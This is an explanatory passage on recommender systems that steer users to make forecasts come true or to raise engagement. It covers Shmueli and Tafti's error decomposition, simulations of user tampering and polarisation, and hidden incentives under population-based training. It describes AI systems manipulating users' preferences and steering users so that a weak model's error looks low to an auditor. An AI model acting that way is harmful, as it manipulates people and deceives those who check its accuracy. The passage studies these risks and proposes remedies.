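*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer Kuaishou recommender with a reward called P-Score. Adding this reward raised watch time by 0.21 percent in the main app and 0.71 percent in a lighter version, and people also watched slightly more videos. In other tests of the training method, watch time rose by 5 to 6 percent while the number of videos watched fell by almost 14 percent. Whether that result counts as an improvement depends on which of the two measures the team chooses.

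### Prediction error as a reward

To build a predict-then-modify system, an engineer can keep all this machinery and replace the reward with

$$r=-(y-\hat y)^2,$$

where $y$ is what the user does and $\hat y$ is the forecast. The forecast has to stay fixed. If the platform could update it during the week, it could also reduce the error honestly, by predicting better.

Suppose Eva and Finn would each use an app for 6 minutes an hour if left alone. The platform forecasts 2 minutes for Eva and 10 for Finn, and it can shift each person's use by up to 3 minutes.

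| | Eva (forecast 2) | Finn (forecast 10) | Total use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| System rewarded for use | 9 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| System rewarded for low error | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1 |

If one user is below their forecast and another is above theirs, a system that maximises engagement pushes both up and makes the forecasts worse, while one that minimises error pushes each user toward their forecast. The error-minimising system gains less from each push as the user gets closer to the forecast. If Finn's forecast is 10 minutes, moving him from 6 minutes to 7 cuts his squared error by 7, while moving him from 9 to 10 cuts it by only 1. Such a system, if it has few treatments to spare, will therefore use them on the people furthest from their forecasts.

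A platform would probably not give up engagement altogether, so its engineers might add a reward of $w$ for each minute of use. The best outcome for the system is then

$$y=\hat y+\frac{w}{2}.$$

With $w$ at 2, the system aims for 3 minutes with Eva and 11 with Finn, so it still pushes her use down. It would stop only if a minute of use were worth 8 points or more. So a platform can steer people toward its forecasts and profit from their attention at the same time, as long as it accepts that everyone ends up slightly above their forecast.

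The same reward would work for other behaviours and other treatments. Shmueli and Tafti suggest that a site could make a user more likely to donate the predicted amount by showing her donations of about that size from her friends.

### Malice, short-sightedness or a mistake

Shmueli and Tafti argue that people could set such an objective "maliciously, myopically, or even erroneously". They give no examples, so readers can judge each possibility only by how plausible it seems.

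A team that wanted to deceive the insurer would have easier options than steering. In the driver case, the platform itself measures the outcome, so the team could invent the results or choose drivers whose habits hardly vary. The advantage of steering is that every number in the report would be true, so an auditor who compared the forecasts with the records of app use would find nothing wrong.

Short-sightedness seems more likely. Shmueli and Tafti imagine a data science team under pressure to show accurate predictions. If managers judge the team on prediction error, someone may give the notification system the same target without asking how the system will meet it. But connecting the team's forecasts to the software that chooses notifications takes deliberate engineering.

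An outright mistake is harder to imagine, but Kuaishou's system shows how a forecast can end up in a reward for an innocent reason. Cai and colleagues divide the actual gap between visits by the predicted gap to reduce noise, and their system scores better when a user returns sooner than predicted. If an engineer used the squared difference between the actual and predicted gaps instead, the system would try to bring Ana back after exactly the predicted 5 hours, and it could score better by delaying her return if she was likely to come back after 2. This would probably not last long at Kuaishou, because the company watches retention closely and would see it fall. The same mistake could survive in a project where prediction error is the only number anyone checks.

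None of the Facebook, ByteDance, LinkedIn, YouTube and Kuaishou systems described so far gets a reward for making a user match a forecast. Kuaishou's comes closest, but it rewards beating the forecast. Facebook's notification software steers toward a target, but the target is the share of notifications that Facebook itself sends.

### When users leave

An engagement objective has a natural limit because people who get too annoyed quit the app, which businesses call churn. Suppose a gentle notification schedule gets 6 minutes of use a day from each user, and 1 percent of users quit after each day. A heavy schedule gets 9 minutes, but 2 percent quit. Over a user's whole time with the app, the gentle schedule brings $6/0.01=600$ minutes and the heavy one $9/0.02=450$. Over a single week, the gentle schedule brings 41 minutes and the heavy one 59.

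Churn restrains the system only if the objective covers a long enough period. YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours was too short to count the loss of a user who gave up on the site a week later.

A policy that maximizes all future use may still lose many people. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models an app that knows what groups of users like but can't tell which group a new user belongs to. The app gets 1 point for every item the user likes, and the user leaves for good at the first item she dislikes. If she likes each item with probability $p$, the expected number of likes is $p/(1-p)$.

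In one example, half the users belong to each of two groups. One kind of content pleases 79 percent of the first group and 81 percent of the second, while another pleases 95 percent of the first group and only 10 percent of the second. An app that looks one step ahead always shows the safer content and gets an average of 4.01 likes per user. The policy that earns the most likes always shows the riskier content, even though nine out of ten people in the second group leave after the first item. It averages 19 likes per user in the first group and 0.11 in the second, for an overall average of 9.56.

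Keinan and Ben-Porat show that the chance of a user leaving acts much like a discount factor on future rewards. This gives the app a reason to keep users, but only in proportion to the reward each is likely to bring. If the app could tell the groups apart, it would show each group the content that group prefers and average 11.6 likes. The model is harsh, since most real users forgive more than one bad recommendation. With more patient users, the losses would come more slowly, but the app would still have a reason to neglect people who bring little reward.

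Churn may not limit a system that minimises prediction error. A user who quits has 0 minutes of use. If Finn quits, his squared error rises from 16 to 100, so the objective strongly favours keeping him. But Eva's falls from 16 to 4 if she quits, so if no gentler method works on her, the system can reduce its error by annoying her until she deletes the app.

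## How much can steering lower the measured prediction error?

Steering can cut the measured error by more than half if the model is biased or users' behaviour is noisy, but steering too strongly makes the error larger. Shmueli and Tafti worked out when each happens by starting from a standard formula for predictions about people who aren't being steered and splitting the error into parts.

### Noise, bias and variance

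Drivers who share a profile $x$, such as the same region and daily distance, have average app use $f(x)$. An individual driver's use is $y=f(x)+\epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The model's prediction for these drivers, $\hat f(x)$, depends on which records the platform trained it on, and another month's records would have given a slightly different prediction. $E[\hat f]$ is the average prediction over all the training samples the platform might have used.

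The prediction error is then the sum of three differences:

$$y-\hat f=\epsilon+\bigl(f-E[\hat f]\bigr)+\bigl(E[\hat f]-\hat f\bigr).$$

Squaring this sum gives three squares and three products. The products average zero, because a new driver's noise has nothing to do with the training data and because the differences between $\hat f$ and its own average cancel out. The expected prediction error is therefore

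$$\mathrm{EPE}(x)=\sigma^2+\mathrm{Bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

Bias here means the true average minus the average prediction, so a negative bias means the predictions are too high. Many textbooks use the opposite sign.

Suppose these drivers use the app for 6 minutes an hour on average and the average prediction is 7.5, so the bias is −1.5. Let the noise be 4, so a driver's use typically differs from the group's average by about 2 minutes, and let the variance of the prediction be 0.25. The expected squared error is $4+2.25+0.25=6.5$. More training data would reduce the variance and a better type of model would reduce the squared bias of 2.25, but neither would reduce the noise.

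### What a treatment changes

Shmueli and Tafti write the treatment as $do(B)$, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl meaning that someone set $B$ instead of just observing it. The distinction matters because drivers who get many notifications may be heavy users anyway, so their records don't show what extra notifications would do to other drivers.

The treatment moves the group's average from $f$ to a new value, $f_{do}$, and may change the noise from $\sigma^2$ to $\tilde\sigma^2$. The difference $f_{do}-f$ is the average effect on drivers with this profile, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. Putting $f_{do}$ in place of $f$ in the derivation gives

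$$\widetilde{\mathrm{EPE}}(x)=\tilde\sigma^2+\bigl(\mathrm{CATE}+\mathrm{Bias}\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

The middle term is zero if the average effect exactly cancels the bias. In the example, the platform would have to raise app use by 1.5 minutes on average.

| Average effect | Noise | (Effect + bias)² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
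| 1.5 minutes | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 1.5 minutes | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 10.5 |

If the noise stays the same, steering lowers the prediction error only when its average effect is more than 0 but less than 3 minutes, which is twice the bias. At 3 minutes, the drivers' average ends up as far above the average prediction as it was below it, so the error is unchanged. At 4 minutes, the error is larger than it would be without steering.

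*Performative Power* shows that a platform with little influence over its users has less to gain from steering them. If the platform could raise these drivers' app use by only half a minute, the error would fall from 6.5 to 5.25.

Steering with the right average effect may not lower the error if people respond differently. Suppose half the drivers ignore the extra notifications and the other half use the app for 3 more minutes. The average effect of 1.5 minutes cancels the bias, but the platform has pushed half the drivers too far and hasn't moved the rest, which adds 2.25 to the noise and brings the error back to 6.5. Shmueli and Tafti therefore see a role for personalised treatments, which can make the errors more even across users as well as smaller on average.

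### How feedback cuts noise

A system that watches each driver through the week can correct for chance events that move a driver away from the predicted behaviour, which a treatment fixed at the start of the week can't do.

Suppose chance events in each half of the week shift a driver's app use by a random amount with a variance of 2, and each shift lasts until the insurer measures the outcome. The two shifts are independent, so the total noise variance is 4. If the platform detects the first shift at midweek and fully reverses it, only the second remains, and the variance falls to 2. With an average effect of 1.5 minutes, this gives the error of 2.25 in the table.

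More frequent corrections lower the noise further. If the same total noise builds up evenly over seven days and the platform reverses half of the accumulated drift each day, the noise on the last day is about 0.76. If it reverses all of the drift each day, the noise is 0.57, which comes from the final day's events.

Feedback works only on changes that last. If a driver's use is high on Saturday because of one long traffic jam, it will return to normal on Sunday on its own. A system that pushes Sunday's use down to make up for Saturday's would raise the noise from 4 to 8. The system has to learn from experience which changes last.

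Drivers with the same profile get the same prediction, so steering them all toward it also makes them more alike. This is why Shmueli and Tafti say that behaviour modification can make users more homogeneous as well as more predictable.

### Accurate, crude and unstable models

How much steering a platform needs depends on its model, and Shmueli and Tafti consider three cases. In the first, the platform has trained a flexible model, such as a deep neural network, on a huge amount of data, so bias and variance are both close to zero and almost all the remaining error is noise. If the noise is 4, moving the group's average by 1 minute would raise the error to 5 if the noise stayed the same, so the move lowers the error only if it also reduces the noise by more than 1. The best treatments therefore hold people steady around their usual average. A platform with an accurate model needs less steering,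 so a platform that plans to steer still has reason to invest in better predictions.

In the second case, the model is too simple for the data. Shmueli and Tafti imagine that risky driving rises with the square of daily distance while the model assumes a straight line. Suppose drivers who cover short, medium and long distances use the app for an average of 2, 5 and 14 minutes an hour. If the three groups are of equal size, the best-fitting straight line predicts 1, 7 and 13. To remove the bias, the platform has to raise the medium-distance drivers' average use by 2 minutes an hour and lower that of the other two groups by 1.

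The average effect across all drivers is zero, although one group now uses the app 40 percent more while driving. The results also lie close to a straight line. An insurer that studied them would conclude that the simple model had the right shape, and would underestimate how sharply risk rises over long distances.

In the third case, the variance is high because the model is sensitive to its training data and the platform has trained it on too little. Shmueli and Tafti argue that any reduction in noise and bias may then be negligible compared with the variance. The treatments may also become erratic, because a small change in the training data can reverse which way the platform pushes a user. A reinforcement learning system would also take longer to learn.

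### A flaw in the derivation

Shmueli and Tafti's conclusion about variance depends on a doubtful step. They treat $f_{do}$ as a number that doesn't vary with the trained model, which lets them drop the product of $f_{do}-E[\hat f]$ and $E[\hat f]-\hat f$ because the second factor averages zero. But they define the treatment as a function of the prediction. If different training data had led to a prediction of 8 minutes instead of 7.5, the platform would have pushed harder and $f_{do}$ would have been higher. That raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the product averages less than zero.

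The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the platform closes a share $s$ of the gap between the group's natural average and whatever the trained model predicts:

$$f_{do}=f+s(\hat f-f).$$

The remaining gap is $(1-s)(f-\hat f)$. Squaring it and averaging over training samples gives

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{EPE}}(x)=\tilde\sigma^2+(1-s)^2\bigl[\mathrm{Bias}^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)\bigr].$$

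Steering therefore shrinks the variance by the same proportion as the squared bias. If the noise stays at 4 and steering closes half the gap, the error is $4+0.25\times 2.5=4.625$. The average effect is then 0.75 minutes, and the published formula gives an error of 4.8125 for that effect.

That difference is small because the variance in the example is small. If the variance were 9, the error without steering would be 15.25. Closing half the gap would reduce it to 6.81, but the published formula gives 13.56. If the platform closed the whole gap, only the noise of 4 would remain, but the formula would give 13 because it would still add the variance of 9.

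So steering can greatly lower an unstable model's measured error if the treatments are strong enough. The typical gap in this example is more than 3 minutes, compared with about 1.6 when the variance is 0.25, and the platform needs treatments that work in both directions. Shmueli and Tafti's points about erratic treatments and slow learning still apply. They also write that steering can hide poor performance caused by high variance, which fits the corrected calculation better than their formula.

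The published formula is exact if the treatment doesn't depend on the particular prediction, for instance if every driver with the profile gets the same extra notifications whatever the model predicts. But a platform that chose treatments this way would not be steering people toward its predictions.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

The formula covers quantities such as minutes of app use, but not yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone votes, which Shmueli and Tafti leave to future research. For those outcomes, they expect a platform to push each user toward whichever one it predicts is more likely, and a short calculation supports this.

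Let $q$ be the forecast probability of a yes, and let $p$ be the true probability. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)+(p-q)^2=q^2+(1-2q)\,p.$$

The expected squared error is the sum of the noise, $p(1-p)$, and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability $p$. The noise is largest when $p$ is one half. If the forecast and $p$ are both 0.6, the error is all noise, 0.24. If the platform raises $p$ to 0.9 while the forecast stays at 0.6, the noise falls to 0.09 and the squared gap rises to 0.09, so the total error falls to 0.18.

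Suppose the platform makes such forecasts for two groups of equal size. It gives one group a 60 percent chance of a yes and the other a 40 percent chance, and both forecasts are right at first. It then pushes the groups' actual chances to 90 and 10 percent.

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy, counting a forecast above 0.5 as a yes | 60% | 90% |
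| Chance of ranking a random yes above a random no, with ties counted as half | 60% | 90% |
| Gap between the forecast and the actual rate | 0 points | 30 points |

Only the last measure, calibration, gets worse. A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the people given a 60 percent chance of doing something do it. Accuracy doesn't reflect this error because forecasts of 60 percent and 90 percent both count as a yes.

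The right-hand side of the formula is linear in $p$, so with a forecast of 0.6 the error keeps falling as steering pushes $p$ past the forecast, and it reaches 0.16 when the user is certain to say yes. With minutes of app use, by contrast, steering stops at the forecast. Raising the true probability by 10 points cuts the error by 0.08 if the forecast is 0.9, by 0.02 if it is 0.6 and not at all if it is 0.5. If everyone is equally easy to influence, a platform that can treat only a few people lowers the error most by treating those whose forecasts are furthest from 0.5.

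Other common ways of scoring forecasts have the same problem. For a fixed forecast, the expected value of any score that depends only on the forecast and one yes-or-no outcome is linear in $p$, so the best result is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ unless both outcomes score the same. Squared error, known as the Brier score for yes-or-no forecasts, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the outcome. McCarthy stated explicitly in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when the forecast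 affects the outcome.

One proposed remedy is to score the platform on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the probabilities that result from it. For example, a customer could take two users with the same forecast and multiply their errors together instead of squaring each one. If the users act independently, the expected product is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, $(p-q)^2$. For a forecast of 0.6, this is 0 if the true probability is also 0.6, and 0.09 if the platform has pushed both users to 0.9. This would remove the reward for pushing people past their forecasts, but it would still reward the platform for moving someone from 0.3 to 0.6 to make a bad forecast come true.

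*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with a yes-or-no outcome. In its example, a hypothetical hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor forecasts but respond better to radiotherapy. When the hospital stops treating them, they die sooner, and the model becomes better at separating those who survive six months from those who don't. The hospital isn't trying to make its forecasts come true, but it would be just as wrong to treat the model's better results as evidence of better care.

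The researchers also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed the outcomes. By the same logic, a platform can't move people away from well-calibrated forecasts without making the calibration worse. But if the forecasts were badly calibrated at first, steering can improve their calibration, so good calibration in a showcase sample doesn't prove that the platform didn't steer its users.

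### Hiding a poor model

A platform that steers users well enough can achieve a low prediction error with barely any model. Suppose each driver uses the app for 6 minutes on average, with a variance of 4, and the platform tosses a coin to predict either 4 or 8 minutes for each driver. These predictions contain no information about the drivers, and without steering their expected squared error is $4+2^2=8$. Predicting 6 minutes for everyone would give an error of 4, the lowest any model could achieve without steering.

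Now the platform closes three quarters of the gap between each driver and the random score, and uses feedback to halve the noise. The remaining gap is half a minute, so the error is $2+0.25=2.25$. This is lower than the error of the best model that predicts without steering, even though a coin toss set the scores. Drivers with high scores now do use the app more than drivers with low ones.

An insurer that sees an error of 2.25 therefore can't tell how good the model is.

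| What the platform did | Error in the showcase sample | Error for drivers nobody steers |
|---|---|---|
| Used an unbiased model on drivers with noise of only 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Used the biased model and steered | 2.25 | 6.5 |
| Tossed coins and steered | 2.25 | 8 |

Under the published formula, the difference between the errors with and without steering is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{EPE}}-\mathrm{EPE}=\tilde\sigma^2-\sigma^2+\mathrm{CATE}^2+2\times\mathrm{CATE}\times\mathrm{Bias}.$$

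To work back to the original error, the insurer would need to know the average effect of steering, and the bias and noise before and after it. The platform could estimate the average effect by leaving a random selection of drivers alone, but Shmueli and Tafti think even the platform may be unable to estimate some of the other quantities. They advise customers to ask for the error the platform measured when it tested the model, before any steering.

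### When the steering stops

The improvement comes from the treatments, so it doesn't carry over to drivers who don't get them. For a new, untreated driver, the average effect is zero and the noise is back at 4, which gives the original error of 6.5. To get the accuracy it saw in the demonstration, a customer would have to buy the treatments along with the predictions or apply equally effective ones itself.

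Even if the effects of steering lasted, they wouldn't lower the insurer's average error much. Suppose the insurer buys scores for 10,000 drivers, including 500 from the showcase sample who stay as predictable as they were on the seventh day. The average error would still be 6.29. If the effects wear off, the showcase drivers also become harder to predict.

An insurer could try to avoid the problem by asking for conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under different circumstances. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution. The platform would give one forecast of a driver's app use with ordinary notifications and another with tailored ones. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast exists if its conditions account for every way the forecast could affect the outcome. But they also distinguish forecasts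 for circumstances that can occur from forecasts for those that can't. If every driver in the showcase gets tailored notifications, the insurer sees no test of the forecast it needs, which is the one for ordinary notifications.

The platform could also keep steering the drivers whose scores it has sold. The predictions would then stay accurate, but the insurer would be paying for scores that the platform makes true by changing how people drive. Shmueli and Tafti find this alarming because the insurer would be either complicit or deceived.

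## Does steering arise when nobody asks for it?

In predict-then-modify, someone has to put the forecast into the reward. If Stuart Russell is right that a feed designed to maximise clicks gets more of them by making people more predictable, steering can arise without anyone making that choice. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote another sentence from his book, in which the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", where the environment is the user's mind. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 blog post, called Russell's claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it.

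For Russell to be right, three separate things have to be true:

1. The items a system shows people change what they click on later.
2. The change brings in more clicks than it costs.
3. The system's training finds the change, although nobody told it to look for one.

The first two conditions were true by assumption in the example of Ana and item B. Whether the app found the plan then depended on its discount factor and on whether its state recorded who had seen B. Most of the research concerns the third condition and uses simulations, where researchers can set the first two themselves.

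### A feed that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender of political news. They first drew a causal influence diagram, in which squares stand for decisions, circles for things the decisions may affect, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for the effect of one thing on another. In the simplest version, the recommendation affects the record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward.

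That version leaves out the user's opinions. Take two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw his friends in the cover photos. The system holds identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle, for opinions that the system can't observe. Since reading can change those opinions, it also needs a new path:

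$$A_t\to\theta_{t+1}\to S_{t+2}\to R_{t+1}.$$

The recommendation $A_t$ changes the user's opinions $\theta$, the opinions affect the record of clicks $S$, and the record determines the reward $R$ for the next recommendation. So a system can earn reward by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second method user tampering. It is learnable if changing the user's opinions would raise the expected reward. A trained system exploits it if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations never changed anyone's opinions. The app that shows Ana item B meets this definition, because it would show her A if B had no effect on her. This is true even if B is the first episode of a good serial, so the definition covers changes a user would welcome as well as ones she would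 resent.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. A "moderate left" user starts with a 30 percent chance for left-wing articles, 25 for centrist and 10 for right-wing. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist has a 40 percent chance for centrist articles and 20 percent for each of the other kinds. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75 percent. Left-wing articles have the matching effect on right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule, in a much simplified form, on research in which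 exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

The system gets one point per click and has a discount factor of 0.999. Its state contains only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning and then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each user. With the left-wing users, it went through three phases.

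- In roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
- In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It went through the same phases with new users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training.

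A short calculation shows how polarising a user can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. If the system shows her 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with 7 right-wing articles, it loses about 2 clicks while it shows them, but her chance then reaches the limit of 75 percent and the total rises to about 18. If each article raised her chance by less than 2.6 percent, polarising her would not increase the total. With 300 recommendations, and ignoring the small discount, an increase of about 0.25 percent per article would be enough. A system can therefore gain clicks from even a weak influence on opinions if a user stays with the platform for long enough.

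The policy did not polarise the centrist user, whose clicks the system cannot change under the rule. It mostly showed him the centrist articles he already preferred. This is good evidence that the policy was responding to the polarising effect and had not just learned to show everyone mixed feeds.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder, bandit-like policy that recommends articles at random for the first third of the run and then keeps to the source with the best average so far. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy even though a less harmful one earned almost as much. But the crude policy also polarises partisan users by accident, since about 3 of its 10 random articles come from the opposing side, and some of its later clicks result from that polarisation. Comparison with a policy that never showed partisans an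 opposing article would better show how much reward came from the tampering.

### A forecaster that exploits its own influence

The news recommender in that simulation counted later rewards, so it was meant to plan ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system could come to exploit its influence even when its designers meant it only to predict, or to maximise only the immediate reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's input data that its own outputs cause. A news feed can cause it by changing what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The shift can also be beneficial, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents the ones it predicts.

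The first test is a prediction task with two targets, both random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the forecast for one target exceeds 0.5, the other target has no variance at the next step. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, a learner that forecasts 0 for both has a combined expected squared error of 2. A learner that keeps forecasting just over 0.5 for the first target increases its error on that target by about 0.25 but removes its error on the second, which lowers the combined error to about 1.25.

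Plain learners passed the test by continuing to forecast 0. They used gradient descent. As usual in supervised learning, it treats the targets as fixed, so it always pulls the forecast back toward 0. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden because the learner behaves as if it weren't there, even though exploiting it would improve the learner's results.

The next experiment added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to forecast more than 0.5 has a lower error, so the outer loop copies it. The outer loop selects on results, which include the effect of each learner's forecasts, so no learner has to model that effect. With large populations, the learners often failed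 the test.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is 0, so the learner should ignore the next round and defect. "Cooperation" here means giving up reward now to improve one's own position later, so it counts as a failure.

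Plain learners defected, but learners trained with the outer loop often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the loop copied learners frequently. They did so even when the loop compared the results of a single round, and so could not have been rewarding them for accepting less now to gain more later. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the loop compares results.

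The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 cooperated in 80 to 90 percent of rounds in 3 of 5 runs. It had no record of its previous move, so it averaged its rewards over both rows of the table. As long as it mostly repeated its previous move, most of its data came from cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, and defecting after defection, which earns −0.5, so cooperation looked no worse than defection. If the state had included the previous move, the learner could have compared the two actions within each row and would have defected.

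This second failure is fragile. The Q-learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, a set that included the first five. It did so only after the researchers gave it an artificial memory of a defection that went badly and set the first round to follow cooperation. Without that start, it always defected. So a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but we can't tell from this experiment how often it would fail to do so in practice.

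The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a reader will click on and puts that type at the top of the page. Readers who like the top article become more likely to come back and more interested in that type of article. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks with an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and 20 without it.

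The outer loop made the networks more accurate sooner, but it also made the readers change faster. Their interests moved further from where they had started, and after a few hundred steps the site usually had only one type of reader left. The extra shift appeared only in networks that were more than 60 percent accurate. Below that, the outer loop caused less shift than plain training, which suggests that a network has to be fairly good before it can benefit from influencing readers. The pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the reader types were about equally common at first and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did.

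This simulation comes closest of all to predict-then-modify because its outer loop rewards accurate predictions of what people will do, though no forecast stays fixed and no customer checks one. A company does by hand what the outer loop does automatically when it runs an A/B test on two prediction models, each with its own group of users, and keeps the one that predicted its group better. If one model made its users more predictable, it scores better for it. This selection is much weaker because a company tests far fewer versions than a large population of learners contains, but it needs no reinforcement learning.

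### How much the simulations assume

Both simulations assume how content changes users. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise partisans, and Krueger and colleagues assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see. Neither simulation can show that real feeds change people in these ways or that a platform would profit if they did. The researchers acknowledge this. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built shift into their news site and that the experiment concerns what the outer loop adds to that shift.

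The simulations provide evidence for Russell's third condition. The learners received only clicks or errors, with no description of how users change, and training still produced policies that exploited the change. But Kasirzadeh and Evans made learning easy. They used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, so if polarising people was the best policy in their small simulation, enough training was bound to find it. Large platforms use neural networks, which have no such guarantee, and choose among millions of items instead of three sources. They also have vastly more data, so it's hard to say whether they are more or less likely to find such a policy.

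Researchers can make fewer assumptions about users by learning their behaviour from logs. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) does this with logs of 2.5 million users and 636 million events from a Chinese-language platform, filtered to 435,000 samples, each with a history of 150 steps. A language model learns to predict from each history whether the user will like, share, save or dislike the next item, and what comment they might leave. Researchers could train a recommender on such simulated users and check whether it exploits effects that nobody wrote into the simulation. The check would be limited by the logs, which may not record other causes of a change in behaviour.

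### Removing the incentive

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If a learner gives up accuracy now to make its users more predictable, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the sacrifice doesn't make the outer loop more likely to copy the first learner. In the two tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of plain learners, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also stopped the Q-learner from settling on cooperation in any run.

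On the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the copies of the site diverge, so a network trained on one set of readers is then moved to a different set. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift in readers' interests at first but led to more drift in the end. Moving between copies eventually made the networks more accurate, and accurate networks show people their favourite topics more often.

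Another remedy changes the reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone released it. They then trained recommenders on the objective

$$\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

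The first term measures how well the recommended items suit the user's current preferences. The second measures how well they suit her initial preferences, and the third how well they suit the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The last two terms fall if a system moves her preferences far from both of these baselines. The experiment gave all three terms equal weight.

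| System | Fit with current preferences | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but it changed people so much that its recommendations would have been worthless to them at the start. The short-sighted system changed them in the same direction, but less, so making a system short-sighted reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

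With the penalty, the long-term system kept people much closer to both baselines. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform that values gains of 0.2 percent would probably consider it large. When they trained the system on the learned user model, as a real platform would have to, engagement fell by 14 percent. They also say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people, so the table doesn't indicate how often that would happen elsewhere.

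Farquhar and colleagues keep the same reward but change which consequences of an action count toward it. Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Their agent evaluates every action as if the person were going to stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

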